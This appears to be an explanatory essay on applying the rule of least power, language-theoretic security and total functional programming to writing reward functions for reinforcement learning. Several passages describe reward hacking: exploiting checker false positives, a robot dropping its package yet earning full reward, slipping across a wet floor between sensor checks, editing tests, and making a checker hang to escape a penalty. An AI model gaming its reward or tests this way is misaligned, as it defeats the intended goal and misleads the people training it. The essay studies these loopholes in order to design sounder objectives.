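# The rule of least power and language-theoretic security as design principles for objectives

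## Objectives, optimizers and the power of languages

The rule of least power, a design principle from web architecture, holds that when several computer languages could do a job, the designer should pick the weakest of them. Language-theoretic security, a school of computer security that Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began to formalise in 2009, gives similar advice about the data that programs accept. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, they and their colleagues argue that an input format should have no more computational power than its purpose needs, since testing is unlikely to find most of the holes in a format too powerful to analyse. Both principles limit a language's power because the more it can express, the less anyone can establish in advance about a text written in it.

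People now also write goals for machine-learning systems, in languages that range from a one-line string comparison to a page of English. Whether the same trade-off should govern the choice of language here is disputed, partly because these systems search over many thousands of attempts for whatever scores well, which ordinary programs do not do with their input.

### Training on a reward

An objective is the statement of what an optimizer is to achieve, in whatever language someone writes it. An optimizer is any process that searches for behaviour scoring well on an objective. The best-studied kind is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts step by step in an environment, either a simulator or a real place. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The policy is the agent's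 way of choosing: for each state, a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1. With γ below 1, early reward counts for more than late reward.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that somebody has to program the reward function even when the robot operates in the real world. The reward evaluator is whatever computes the reward. We call it a checker if it is an ordinary program (many papers use "verifier") and a judge if it is a language model reading a prompt or a list of criteria.

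Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies this to language models, and most open reasoning models now depend on it, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. The model writes a group of answers to one question. A checker extracts the final answer from each and compares it with an answer key, or runs each answer as a program against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. A common training method, group relative policy optimization, then computes for each answer

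advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two answers out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25, so training pushes the policy towards those two and away from the other six. Correctness enters this calculation only through the checker. Whatever the checker accepts, training amplifies, mistakes included.

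A false positive is a wrong output that the evaluator rewards. A false negative is a right output that it rejects. For example, a checker that compares strings rejects "0.5" if the answer key has "1/2". Suppose the evaluator randomly rewards a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the learning signal is multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and rewarded no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and rewarded 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50.

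Many checkers catch only some errors, because they test conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for a right answer. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concludes that a failed check is evidence that the answer is wrong, while a pass means only that the checker found none of the errors it tests for.

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the computed reward without achieving the intended goal, or while harming it. False positives make it possible, but a policy can learn to cause only those that depend on something in its output, such as a keyword or a format, and not those that occur at random. It must also produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers who train models on their own objectives, describes high scores from the automatic grader combined with low scores from human experts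 as a practical sign of reward hacking.

### A ladder of languages

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings, and its power is how much machinery it takes to tell whether a string belongs to it. Noam Chomsky ranked languages this way in the 1950s. *Seventy Years of Parsing*, by Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, updates this ranking and places common file formats on it.

Regular languages are the least powerful class that matters here. A finite-state machine can recognise any of them. It has a fixed number of states, and each symbol it reads determines which state it moves to next. Its only memory is its current state. Web addresses form a regular language, although the full pattern for them is so unwieldy that programmers usually generate it with code.

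A finite-state machine cannot recognise JSON, the text format in which web services exchange data, because JSON allows lists inside lists to any depth. A machine with ten states that reads ten opening brackets must be in the same state at two different depths, because there are eleven depths, from zero to ten. It then behaves identically in both cases, so it cannot check for the right number of closing brackets in each. Adding a stack, a pile on which the machine can put symbols and from which it can take only the top one, solves this. A finite-state machine with a stack is called a pushdown automaton, and the languages that pushdown automata recognise are the context-free languages.

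The Turing machine is at the top. It can read and write anywhere on an unlimited tape, so it can carry out any computation. A programming language is Turing-complete if its programs can do the same, as Python's can.

Python also shows that the ladder measures two easily confused things, how hard it is to check a program's syntax and how hard it is to predict what the program will do. Deciding whether a text is well-formed Python is easy, but predicting its behaviour may not be. Lucas and colleagues give the example of PDF files, which can contain JavaScript. Checking the script's syntax is tractable, but checking that it will run without error is impossible in general. For objectives, the main question is which behaviour will earn the reward, and that is a question of the harder kind.

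As languages become more powerful, algorithms can answer fewer questions about them. An algorithm can always decide whether two descriptions of regular languages define the same language. This is also possible for context-free languages, such as JSON, that a pushdown automaton can recognise without guessing between moves. No algorithm can do this for all context-free languages, though one can still decide whether a context-free grammar generates any strings.

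### The halting problem and its scope

The losses are much larger for Turing-complete languages. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for every program and input, and Christopher Strachey later gave a short version of the argument. If a function `halts` always returned the right answer, we could write a program `g` that calls `halts` on `g` itself, then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. Either answer would then be wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

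Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result about stopping to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no single procedure can decide, for all programs, which have it. So no procedure can take an arbitrary Python reward function and always determine whether some bad outcome would earn full marks.

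The theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for every program, though people often take it to rule out more. Rice added that special methods will exist for particular functions. Automatic tools have established that certain Windows device-driver routines always return, and a careful reader can settle most questions about a ten-line function. The theorem also doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop.

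In a total language, every accepted program terminates on every input, so the halting problem does not arise. But guaranteed termination does not by itself make other questions about a program's behaviour decidable. Rice showed that his undecidability result still holds for functions that always return a value, and even for the primitive recursive functions, a much narrower class that programs can compute with loops whose length is fixed in advance.

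Real computers have finite memory, so in principle any such question could be answered by trying every configuration, but a machine with a million two-state parts has 2^1,000,000 configurations, too many to try. A time limit is more useful in practice, because an operator who stops every reward program after two minutes doesn't need to know whether it would have halted. However, the limit doesn't help the operator determine which outputs the program rewards.

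### One task in three languages

A warehouse robot must collect a package and deliver it to a dock without crossing a wet floor. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a task with the same structure, in which an agent carries coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations.

Three events matter: `pickup`, when the gripper closes on the package; `dock`, when the robot reaches the dock; and `wet`, when a wheel touches wet floor. The shelf and the dock are in different places. As a finite-state machine, the objective is this:

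| State | `wet` | `pickup` on dry floor | `dock` on dry floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | go to Failed, reward 0 | go to Carrying, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
| Carrying | go to Failed, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | go to Done, reward 1 |

This is a reward machine, a finite-state machine that gives reward on its transitions as events occur. Each run ends at Done or Failed. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the same two kinds of end state, an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure from which the agent cannot recover.

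The same objective in Python takes the complete record of a run, one set of events per step:

```python
def reward(history):
    carrying = False
    for events in history:
        if "wet" in events:
            return 0
        if carrying and "dock" in events:
            return 1
        if "pickup" in events:
            carrying = True
    return 0
```

A rubric, a list of weighted criteria in natural language, each of which a judge marks as met or not met, might read:

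- The robot collects the package. (2 points)
- The robot delivers the package to the dock. (5 points)
- The robot does not cross a wet floor. (3 points)

The table and the function reward exactly the same runs and share a flaw. Neither has an event for dropping the package, so a robot that picks it up, drops it and drives to the dock without it still earns the full reward. If carrying the package slows the robot down, discounting makes dropping it more rewarding. Adding a `drop` event, with a transition from Carrying back to Searching, fixes the table, and two more lines fix the function.

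A judge reading "delivers the package" would probably refuse to give the empty-handed robot credit for delivery, if it had footage of the dock. But under the rubric, a robot that delivers the package straight through a puddle gets 7 points out of 10, and one that never leaves its charging station gets 3. The rubric's author could add a sentence making the wet floor disqualifying, but the judge would still have to interpret "cross" and "wet" each time. The rubric has no obvious place on the ladder, since no fixed rule leads from its English words to a score.

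Developers already choose among such languages. OpenAI's guide to a service it is retiring lists string comparison, arithmetic formulas that combine several scores, arbitrary Python, and an English prompt to a second model. Microsoft, whose service has similar options, calls grading by a model flexible but nondeterministic and recommends code when the score must be the same every time.

### Four places where power can sit

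The choice of how powerful a language to use is most visible in the objective itself, which can be written as a table of states, a Python function, English or something in between. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) applies the hierarchy of formal languages to reward machines. A plain reward machine can reward any behaviour that a regular language describes, one with a stack can handle tasks such as delivering an arbitrary number of parcels, and one with two or more counters is as powerful as a Turing machine.

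Power can also come from the input that the reward evaluator reads. The warehouse function reads sets drawn from three events, which are very simple input. If it read the robot's own written report, or a program that a language model had just produced, the optimizer would be writing the input, and in a far richer language. Sassaman and colleagues treat computational power in an input as a privilege granted to the sender, and they would grant it sparingly. The idea has reached AI systems. At LangSec (2026), a workshop on language-theoretic security, Hugo O'Connor presented a protocol that restricts all messages between software agents to deterministic context-free languages.

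The three events are a little less simple than they look, though, because a labelling function has to turn camera images and wheel positions into `wet`, and that function may be a neural network or any amount of ordinary code. Lucas and colleagues raise a similar worry about parsing. If a restricted grammar can call an arbitrary function to interpret a length field, that function may restore the power the grammar's designers left out.

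The state that a reward program can reach (files, network, memory, the records of earlier runs) is separate from the power of its language. OpenAI's Python graders combine an unrestricted language with narrow reach. They can run any code of less than 256 kB, but have no network access and are limited to two minutes, 2 GB of memory and 1 GB of disk. Conversely, a trivial string comparison can run in a process that can overwrite the training data. The policy's own reach also matters. Gupta and Joshi list several points where errors enter training, including access that lets the policy alter the checker or its surroundings. A policy that can edit the tests can pass them without exploiting a flaw in them.

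The objective also depends on the environment. A warehouse simulator is a large program in a Turing-complete language, and it has bugs of its own. If it tests for contact with the floor ten times a second, a fast enough robot can cross a narrow wet patch between two tests without triggering `wet`. The four-state table then works as written but gives the reward for a run that its author wanted to forbid.

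The schools disagree about which of these to restrict. The rule of least power, applied to objectives, restricts the language of the reward, while language-theoretic security starts with the input. Advocates of least authority, the practice of giving a program only the access it needs, care more about what a reward program can access than about the language it is written in. Those who favour rubrics doubt that any restricted language can state what people want from a capable system.

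## The rule of least power and how the web moved away from it

The rule of least power began as advice about publishing. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, wanted different programs to be able to change a web page's layout, extract a table of contents or index the page, so he chose not to make HTML, the language of web pages, a programming language. In *Principles of Design*, a personal note also titled "Axioms of Web Architecture", Berners-Lee (1998) generalized that the weaker a language is, the more other people can do with data written in it. He admitted that power has its attractions, and called a powerful language "an open-ended hook into which anything can be placed". The 1998 date is approximate. Berners-Lee (2005) thought he had added the passage in January 2002, but the file's revision history shows its heading and the sentence about HTML in September 1999.

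### The finding of 2006

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets standards for the web, and its Technical Architecture Group oversees the web's overall design. In June 2005 the group noticed that its description of web architecture left out the principle. Norman Walsh of Sun Microsystems and Noah Mendelsohn (2005) of IBM supported adding it, and in February 2006 the group published a finding edited by Mendelsohn and Berners-Lee.

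Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn (2006), in *The Rule of Least Power*, start from reuse. People search, combine and browse web pages with a wide range of tools, often in ways the author never imagined. Their principle is that "Powerful languages inhibit information reuse", because usually the only way to find out what a program in a Turing-complete language does is to run it. The good practice that follows is to use the least powerful language suitable for expressing information, constraints or programs on the web. They rank languages roughly like this:

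| Kind of language | Examples |
|---|---|
| Plain description | HTML, the contents of most databases |
| Limited logic | access control lists, regular expressions |
| Nearly Turing-complete | PDF, some versions of SQL |
| Turing-complete, though people seldom use it that way | XSLT, stronger versions of SQL |
| Turing-complete and functional | Haskell |
| Turing-complete and imperative | Java, JavaScript, C |

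SQL is a language for database queries. XSLT turns documents in XML, a general text format for structured data, into other formats such as HTML. The last three rows have equal computing power, so their order must be based on something else, such as how easily people and tools can analyse typical programs.

Their main example is a weather report. If an author publishes it in RDF, a format that represents facts as simple data, a reader can put the figures in a table, average them, plot them or combine them with other data. If the author publishes it as an applet, a small Java program that runs inside the page, it may look better, but a search engine will not be able to identify the weather data or even the page's topic.

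"The Rule of Least Power" adds that weaker languages are usually easier to secure. A bug-free program for matching regular expressions (text patterns) lacks many of the dangers of a system that runs C++. The history of XSLT in browsers shows how much this advantage depends on the program being bug-free.

The editors added most of the finding's qualifications in response to comments on earlier drafts. They logged these comments in the January 2006 draft, *The Principle of Least Power*. Bill de hOra objected that the principle might not be applicable because people so often add power to deliberately weak languages. The editors responded by warning that the language must be powerful enough for the job, since clumsy workarounds for a weak one add complexity. The final version also allows for cases where the more powerful language is the standard, or where authors use a powerful language so simply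 that the information stays clear.

A subset of a powerful language may also satisfy the rule. JSON, for example, is a small part of JavaScript that can express data but not programs. Mark Baker pointed out that some programs read JSON by passing it to JavaScript's `eval` function, which runs whatever code it receives. A sender could then supply a program instead of data, so the subset protects only receivers that check that their input is valid JSON.

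Jon Hanna asked whether anything besides the language was worth considering. JavaScript in a browser can use browser features, and sometimes operating system features, that XSLT cannot. Mendelsohn was inclined to leave out this difference in access, and the finding doesn't discuss it, although it is the concern behind least authority.

### Objections from the mailing list

Subscribers to www-tag, the group's public mailing list, argued about the principle before the finding existed. In August 2005 Len Bullard, of the software company Intergraph, blamed the web's simplicity for making it easy to steal songs and photos. Mendelsohn (2005) replied that the principle applies only to a choice between languages that both solve the problem, including its security requirements. Bullard (2005) answered that, by this reasoning, it would have been better to build the Great Pyramid from mud bricks and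 a Space Shuttle from Lego. Joe Gregorio (2005) countered that over-engineering is as much of a problem as under-engineering, and gave the example of plasterboard, which he doesn't measure to a thirty-second of an inch.

Mendelsohn's answer works, but it leaves most of the difficulty in deciding which language is "suitable", so two people can accept the rule and still disagree about almost every application of it.

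In March 2006, Roger Cutler (2006) described practical problems with the rule. He had shown the finding to colleagues at the oil company Chevron, who used it to support positions he doubted it was meant to justify. He had tried to follow the rule and given up, because few of his users would learn declarative languages, in which an author describes the desired result instead of the steps to reach it. Projects also tended to grow until the author either resorted to obscure constructions or started again in a full programming language.

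Mendelsohn suggested starting with an obvious case in which Chevron built all its web pages in JavaScript, even the static ones, with just enough HTML to launch the script. Visitors would see nothing wrong, but search engines would have trouble finding the pages. He called the example "somewhat contrived", since few people were tempted to build static pages that way.

Pat Hayes (2006), a researcher in knowledge representation, found the example convincing but thought it supported a different rule, about how accessible information is to programs that its author didn't have in mind. The finding was about computing power, and Hayes saw little connection between the two. He named expressive power, or what a language can state, as a third dimension. Some Turing-complete languages can state very little. First-order logic, which can state a great deal, raises questions that no program can settle.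 Hayes also doubted that it made sense to discuss the computability of HTML.

Mendelsohn (2006) replied that the finding explicitly refers to many kinds of power and only advises authors to weigh the risks. That is true of the text, but Hayes's point still holds. A photograph of a price list contains no computation, yet a search engine in 2006 could not extract the prices from it. The rule protects people's ability to extract information with their own tools, and low computing power is only one thing that helps them do so.

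Harry Halpin (2006) defended the rule in a way that avoids this problem. He argued that nobody on an open web knows in advance who will read a page, so authors should choose languages whose properties are known beforehand. He had earlier used database queries as an example. According to Halpin (2005), SQL was originally not Turing-complete because database researchers wanted a guarantee that every query would return a result, but the 1999 version no longer had that guarantee.

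Bullard had a more serious objection than the one about Lego. He first dismissed the rule as politeness in communication rather than computer science (Bullard, 2006). He then argued that reuse comes from ["stripping intentions"] out of what one publishes. He was contrasting bare data with an object, which carries the functions meant to be used with it. Bare data suits many readers because each can interpret it in their own way, but the sender has less control over how they interpret it. He warned that this could be a very bad idea in a command-and-control system.

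### How far the rule was meant to reach

The argument resumed in 2012 on xmlschema-dev, a list for people who write schemas, the rules that XML documents must satisfy. Roger Costello (2012), in *The Rule of Least Power*, considered a field whose value must be red, white or blue. A schema can list the three values. It can use the regular expression `red|white|blue`. Or it can use a test in XPath, a more powerful language for querying XML:

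```
. = ('red', 'white', 'blue')
```

A person can read all three at a glance, but a program that has to find the permitted values in any schema cannot assume that every case will be this simple. It can just copy the values out of the list, but for the other two it must handle whatever regular expressions or XPath allow. How hard it is to build an analysis tool therefore depends on everything people could write in the language, even if most of them write something simple.

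Michael Kay (2012), a developer of XML software, was uncomfortable with the rule as an architectural principle. He argued that systems have to change, so designers should choose technologies that leave room for future requirements. Daniel Dui agreed that more powerful constructs can make a schema easier to extend, though probably also harder for others to understand and adopt.

Kevin Braun (2012) then pointed out that the finding was about reuse of information on the web and was not advice to choose the weakest way to do everything. Mendelsohn (2012) confirmed this and called Costello's version much too strong. He said the message was only that using JavaScript often has drawbacks. Pete Cordell (2012) replied that the qualifications turned the rule into a guideline. He added that a world with four data formats of different strengths might be more complicated than one that used only the strongest.

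Mendelsohn (2005) had earlier read the principle more broadly on the same list, invoking it in a discussion of schema design and suggesting that SQL succeeded partly because a declarative language is easier to optimise. Still, the finding supports only a claim about publishing, so anyone who wants to apply it to objectives needs a separate argument.

### What web authors did

Within two years of the finding, W3C bloggers were discussing the trend against it. *The impact of Javascript and XMLHttpRequest on web architecture*, a 2007 post, described pages whose scripts fetch data and compute the HTML that appears on screen. It said that such pages put search engines and people who read a page's source at a disadvantage. Some of these pages were badly designed, but others could not have worked any other way, and the post concluded that those did not break the rule.

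Mendelsohn's contrived example has since become an ordinary way to build a website. In July 2025 the median mobile home page loaded 22 KB of HTML and 632 KB of JavaScript, according to the *Page Weight* chapter of HTTP Archive's annual *Web Almanac* (2025). Its total weight had tripled in ten years, from 845 KB to about 2.56 MB. The *Web Almanac* covers 16.2 million sites and reports that 98.1% of pages request at least one JavaScript file. These figures don't measure how many pages keep their content in scripts, because much JavaScript runs menus, advertising or visitor statistics while the text stays in the HTML.

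The descriptive languages grew too. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn had praised CSS, which controls the appearance of pages, as easy to analyse. CSS has since gained conditional expressions, and Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 147* (2026) announced a function to help authors choose colours with enough contrast. These additions are examples of the bolting-on that de hOra described, although they can also let authors avoid JavaScript.

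Programmers sometimes say that HTML5 is now Turing-complete. The claim goes back to 2011, when Eli Fox-Epstein built Rule 110 using HTML and CSS, without JavaScript. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each on or off, in which a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook had proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation if the row is long enough.

The claim needs qualifying because a page of fixed size has a finite number of cells, and in Fox-Epstein's version a person has to keep pressing keys to continue the computation. It also depends on combining HTML with CSS. A search engine that ignores the styling can still read the page's text, which supports Hayes's view that computing power and accessibility are separate matters.

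### The removal of XSLT

Google switched XSLT off in Chrome 158, which reached the stable channel on 17 November 2026. Individual sites and managed company computers can keep it until August 2027. WinFuture's *Google und Microsoft streichen XSLT* (2026) reports that Microsoft is also disabling it in Edge, and the Firefox and Safari projects have indicated similar plans. Eric Meyer (2025), in *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT*, traces the proposal to a meeting of browser makers where someone from Mozilla raised it.

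XSLT fit the rule fairly well. It is Turing-complete, but Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn thought its functional style could make programs easier to analyse. It also let authors keep their data in plain XML. In *Wer sieht schon gerne XML?* (2026), Matthias Pfefferle describes using XSLT to turn his blog's feed into a readable page without JavaScript, while feed readers went on using the same XML file. In a plea on WebKit Bugzilla, the public bug tracker for Safari's engine, developers of telecoms equipment say one XML source serves both their machines and their users, on devices that last 7 to 15 years.

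Google's reasons for removing XSLT, given in Chrome for Developers' *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser*, were security and disuse. Chrome ran XSLT with an ageing C/C++ library, and old code of this sort is prone to memory errors that can let attackers run their own programs. Only about 0.02% of page loads used XSLT. The finding's remark about security depends on a bug-free processor, but in Chrome the processor was the security risk. Browser makers have to maintain their JavaScript engines anyway, but every extra language needs its own processor, which someone has to keep secure. This strengthens Cordell's case for having fewer formats.

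The substitute for built-in XSLT is a script. Christian Lawson-Perfect (2026), who maintains a mathematics testing system that uses XSLT, found that the script was 1.4 MB and took a couple of seconds to load.

The effect on sitemaps supports the rule, because their data stayed usable after Chrome stopped running the separate program that displayed it. Many sites publish a sitemap, an XML list of their pages for search engines, and used XSLT to make it readable for people. Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026) checked 36 New Zealand sitemaps and found nine that now appear in Chrome as raw code. Search engines are unaffected because they read the XML directly, and Dan Taylor's *Your WordPress Sitemap Isn't Broken* (2026) advises site owners against unnecessary fixes.

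### Why authors chose power, and who paid

Web authors had good reasons to choose JavaScript. It could do things HTML could not, and it left room for whatever a client might ask for next, the headroom Kay wanted. Cutler's experience suggests that many who started with a weaker language would have ended up using JavaScript anyway.

Site authors also lost little by using more JavaScript. Arjen Karel's *Total JavaScript payload and the Core Web Vitals* (2026) measured how quickly sites respond when a visitor clicks or types. The median delay was 79 milliseconds on sites with under 250 KB of JavaScript and 99 milliseconds on those with over 1 MB, a difference that few visitors would notice. Heavy pages are a greater burden on people with slow phones or expensive data, as HTTP Archive points out.

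The problem that Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn predicted did occur, mainly for third parties. Google announced in 2014 that its indexing system had begun running the JavaScript on many pages. This solved much of the problem for Google, which was able to run a large share of the web's code. HTTP Archive reports that the crawlers AI companies use to collect text do not run JavaScript, and warns that sites which depend on it could be underrepresented in training data. A site's author who cares only about visitors and Google may never notice the problem.

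### What carries over to objectives

The rule benefits people and tools that analyse a text somebody else wrote. Web pages have many such readers, but a reward function may have none if its author writes it for one training run and nobody looks at it again. Rewriting a reward function from Python into a table of states is worth the effort only if someone or something will analyse it, whether an auditor, a verification tool or a training algorithm that uses the table's structure.

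Bullard's objection applies more strongly to objectives than to weather data. Readers of weather data can supply their own purpose, but an objective has to convey one. The warehouse table in the previous section was easy to analyse, yet it rewarded a robot that had dropped its package because the table didn't include the reason for going to the dock. An analyst can find such a gap only if they know the purpose from another source.

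If people do analyse an objective, a weak language may be more useful for it than it was for the web. When Google couldn't read a page's code, it could run the page instead, because it usually needed only what a visitor would see. Running a reward function on a thousand sample behaviours reveals only the rewards for those thousand. Training can find other behaviours that nobody thought to sample, and ruling those out in advance requires reasoning about the function itself.

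## Total functional programming and guaranteed termination

Reasoning about a function is easiest when its definition behaves like an equation. Functional languages such as Haskell aim for this. A program is a set of equations, and a reader can replace one side with the other as in school algebra. David Turner, a computer scientist who designed several such languages, argued that they miss this aim because they permit programs that never finish. Turner's *Total Functional Programming* (2004) gives the example of a supposed function from integers to integers:

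```haskell
loop n = 1 + loop n
```

Setting n to 0 gives `loop 0 = 1 + loop 0`, and subtracting `loop 0` from both sides gives 0 = 1. The subtraction would be valid if `loop 0` were an integer, but its evaluation never ends, even though the language gives it an integer type. Turner's *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995) had already pointed out that in such languages even e − e = 0 is unsafe, as is ordinary proof by induction. Turner proposed a total language, in which every expression of integer type produces an integer.

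### Finite data and endless data

Turner's 1995 design has three rules. The first requires every built-in operation to return a value for every input, so 0/0 needs a value, and Turner chose 0. The second bars data types that contain functions taking that same type as input, because these let a programmer build a loop without visible recursion. The third, which programmers notice most, allows a function to call itself only on a part of its input, such as the rest of a list or one branch of a tree. Finite data has a finite number of parts, so the calls must stop, and a compiler can check this rule from the program's text.

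Requiring each recursive call to take a part of the original argument excludes some programs that do terminate. The usual fast way to compute xⁿ calls itself on n/2, which is smaller than n but not a part of it in the compiler's sense. Turner rewrote it to use the list of n's binary digits, dropping one digit per call. Quicksort also breaks the rule, but a related method, Treesort, follows it and makes exactly the same comparisons. Turner estimated that about 80% of ordinary algorithms already follow the rule, and admitted that Euclid's method for greatest common divisors was hard to write naturally under it.

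Some programs should not terminate. *Data and Codata* (2007) explains the difficulty using Bloop, Douglas Hofstadter's language in which programmers fix the number of repetitions of each loop in advance. Nobody can write an operating system in Bloop, because an operating system has to run until the user shuts it down. Turner's solution was a separate type for possibly infinite data, which he called codata. A function that produces codata may call itself forever, as long as it delivers a piece of output before each call. Ordinary recursion over codata is illegal because it might never end.

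Telford and Turner, in *Ensuring Termination in ESFP*, wanted the compiler to enforce both restrictions automatically. Simple checks on codata can be too cautious, though. Abel and Pientka, in *Wellfounded Recursion with Copatterns*, discuss a definition of this form, where `cons` puts an element at the front of a stream:

```haskell
g f = cons 0 (f (g f))
```

A stream can be defined as 0 followed by the result of applying `f` to the stream itself. If `f` adds one to every element, the stream is 0, 1, 2 and so on. If `f` removes the first element, the stream's second element is defined as itself and can never be computed. A check based only on the position of the recursive call cannot distinguish these cases. Abel and Pientka's types record how much input a function needs to produce a given amount of output, so the compiler can accept the first definition and reject the second.

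### What a total language gives up

A total language cannot express every function that always terminates, and its own interpreter is among those it must leave out. Suppose it had an interpreter `run`, where `run p x` is the result of program `p` on input `x`. A programmer could then define

```haskell
d p = run p p + 1
```

`d` applied to its own text would return a number one larger than the number it returns, which again implies 0 = 1. A Turing-complete language avoids the contradiction because `d` never returns when applied to itself.

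Turner thought programmers could live with the fact that a total language cannot contain its own interpreter. A slightly stronger total language can contain the interpreter for the first, a stronger one still can contain the interpreter for the second, and so on. A total language can also express its own compiler, which matters more in practice. By a result of Kurt Gödel's, Turner's language includes every function that is provably total from the usual axioms of arithmetic. It would be hard to find a sensible reward calculation outside that class.

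One important exception is a checker that runs programs written by the policy, as checkers for coding tasks do. Those programs may loop forever, so the checker needs a way to stop them. McBride, in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, calls it a "false confession" to say that totality means giving up Turing-completeness. A total program can represent an arbitrary recursive computation as a series of requests for further calls, without specifying how they are carried out. Whoever runs it can then stop after granting, say, a million requests. A coding checker should work this way, though someone still has to choose the limit.

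### The warehouse reward as a total function

The warehouse objective fits Turner's discipline without any contortions. Here it is in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose rules for recursion are close to Turner's. Each entry `e` in the record of a run has three true-or-false fields:

```lean
def reward (carrying : Bool) : List Events → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | e :: rest =>
    if e.wet then 0
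    else if carrying && e.dock then 1
    else reward (carrying || e.pickup) rest
```

The calculation starts with `carrying` set to false. The function is a fold, which means it goes through a list once and carries a small summary from each element to the next. Its only recursive call is on `rest`, which is shorter than the list it came from, so the function clearly terminates.

A programmer might instead read events from the robot as they happen:

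```python
def reward(robot):
    carrying = False
    while True:
        events = robot.next_events()
        if "wet" in events:
            return 0
        if carrying and "dock" in events:
            return 1
        if "pickup" in events:
            carrying = True
```

If the robot never leaves its charging station, this function never returns, so it produces no reward for training, not even 0.

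The Python function in the first section can also hang, even though it uses a `for` loop over `history`, because Python will accept a live feed in place of a finished record. Turner's types separate the two, with a finished record as data and a live feed as codata. For a live feed, a total language would require a function from a stream of events to a stream of rewards, one per step. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is below 1, rewards after step n add at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) to the discounted total, so a trainer can stop at step n and know the maximum error.

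### Terminating rewards can still be slow or wrong

Totality guarantees an answer eventually, which may be far too late. Ackermann's function obeys Turner's rules:

```haskell
A 0     n     = n + 1
A (m+1) 0     = A m 1
A (m+1) (n+1) = A m (A (m+1) n)
```

In every recursive call, either the first number goes down, or it stays the same and the second goes down. Yet `A 4 2` is 2^65,536 − 3, a number with 19,729 digits, and these rules reach it by adding one at a time. A reward function that computed `A 4 2` before returning a reward would pass the termination check but never finish on any real machine.

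Termination also doesn't make a reward correct. The Lean function above still has the dropped-package flaw. Turner's first rule can even hide a mistake. Suppose an author penalises the robot for its average number of collisions per delivery. A robot that stays in its charger has no collisions and no deliveries, so if 0/0 is 0, it gets a perfect score. If 0/0 caused an error instead, the author would probably discover the problem early. For the first element of an empty list, Turner suggested the better approach of making the programmer supply the value to return. Similarly, requiring the author to specify the penalty for a robot with no deliveries would make them consider that case.

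### A timeout is part of the objective

The usual remedy for hanging, a time limit with a reward of 0 for any program that exceeds it, is much cruder. With a ten-minute limit on the open-ended warehouse function, the robot in its charger gets 0, as the author presumably wanted, but so does a robot that delivers the package in eleven minutes. The limit gives the task a deadline that isn't in the reward function. If a clock on the simulation computer measures it, the robot has less simulated time to deliver the package whenever that computer is busy.

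Turner described a timeout built into the program, which he called a "sledge-hammer". The programmer adds an argument set to an upper limit on the number of steps and reduces it by one at each call. The compiler then accepts the recursion because the count is finite data. (Some rules for embedded software require a fixed bound on every loop for much the same reason.) For an objective, a step count is better than a clock because it gives the same result on every machine. The author must also specify what happens when the count reaches zero.

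The reward for a timeout affects what the policy learns. A reward of 0 is fairly safe if 0 is the lowest possible reward. But if wrong answers get −1 and timeouts get 0, a policy that cannot solve a problem does better by making the checker hang. Excluding timed-out answers from the training batch has a similar effect, because training then makes wrong answers less likely without discouraging answers that time out.

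### Proof checkers as reward evaluators

Proof checkers are probably the largest current use of total languages to compute rewards. The objective is a theorem's statement, the policy writes a proof, and a checker such as Lean accepts or rejects it. Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning with Lean to build the system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean's timeline also lists Aristotle, a mathematical system that Harmonic released in 2025.

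Here totality is a condition of the checker's being right at all. In Lean a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a program of that type. A program that loops forever could be given any type, just as `loop 0` passes for an integer, so it could prove anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* compares this to arguing that a proposition is true because it is true. Lean still lets people write such programs, but it controls what proofs can do with them:

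| Kind of recursive definition | What Lean requires | What proofs can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Each call is on a smaller part of the input | Use it fully |
| Well-founded | A proof that some measure shrinks at each call | Use it fully, though computing with it is often slow |
| `partial` | The result type has at least one value | Mention it, but not look inside |
| `unsafe` | No termination proof | Nothing |

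The automatic check can depend on how a condition is written. The manual shows a countdown function that Lean rejects when its test for zero reads `n == 0` and accepts when it reads `n = 0`, because only the second gives Lean a fact it can use in the termination proof.

The programs that search for proofs can be as powerful as their authors like, because Lean relies only on its kernel, a small program that checks the finished proof in a minimal language. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a checker, the kernel mainly simplifies expressions, works out their types, decides whether two expressions are equal by definition, and checks declarations of new data types. It is small enough for outsiders to reimplement. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 checkers in a public collection.

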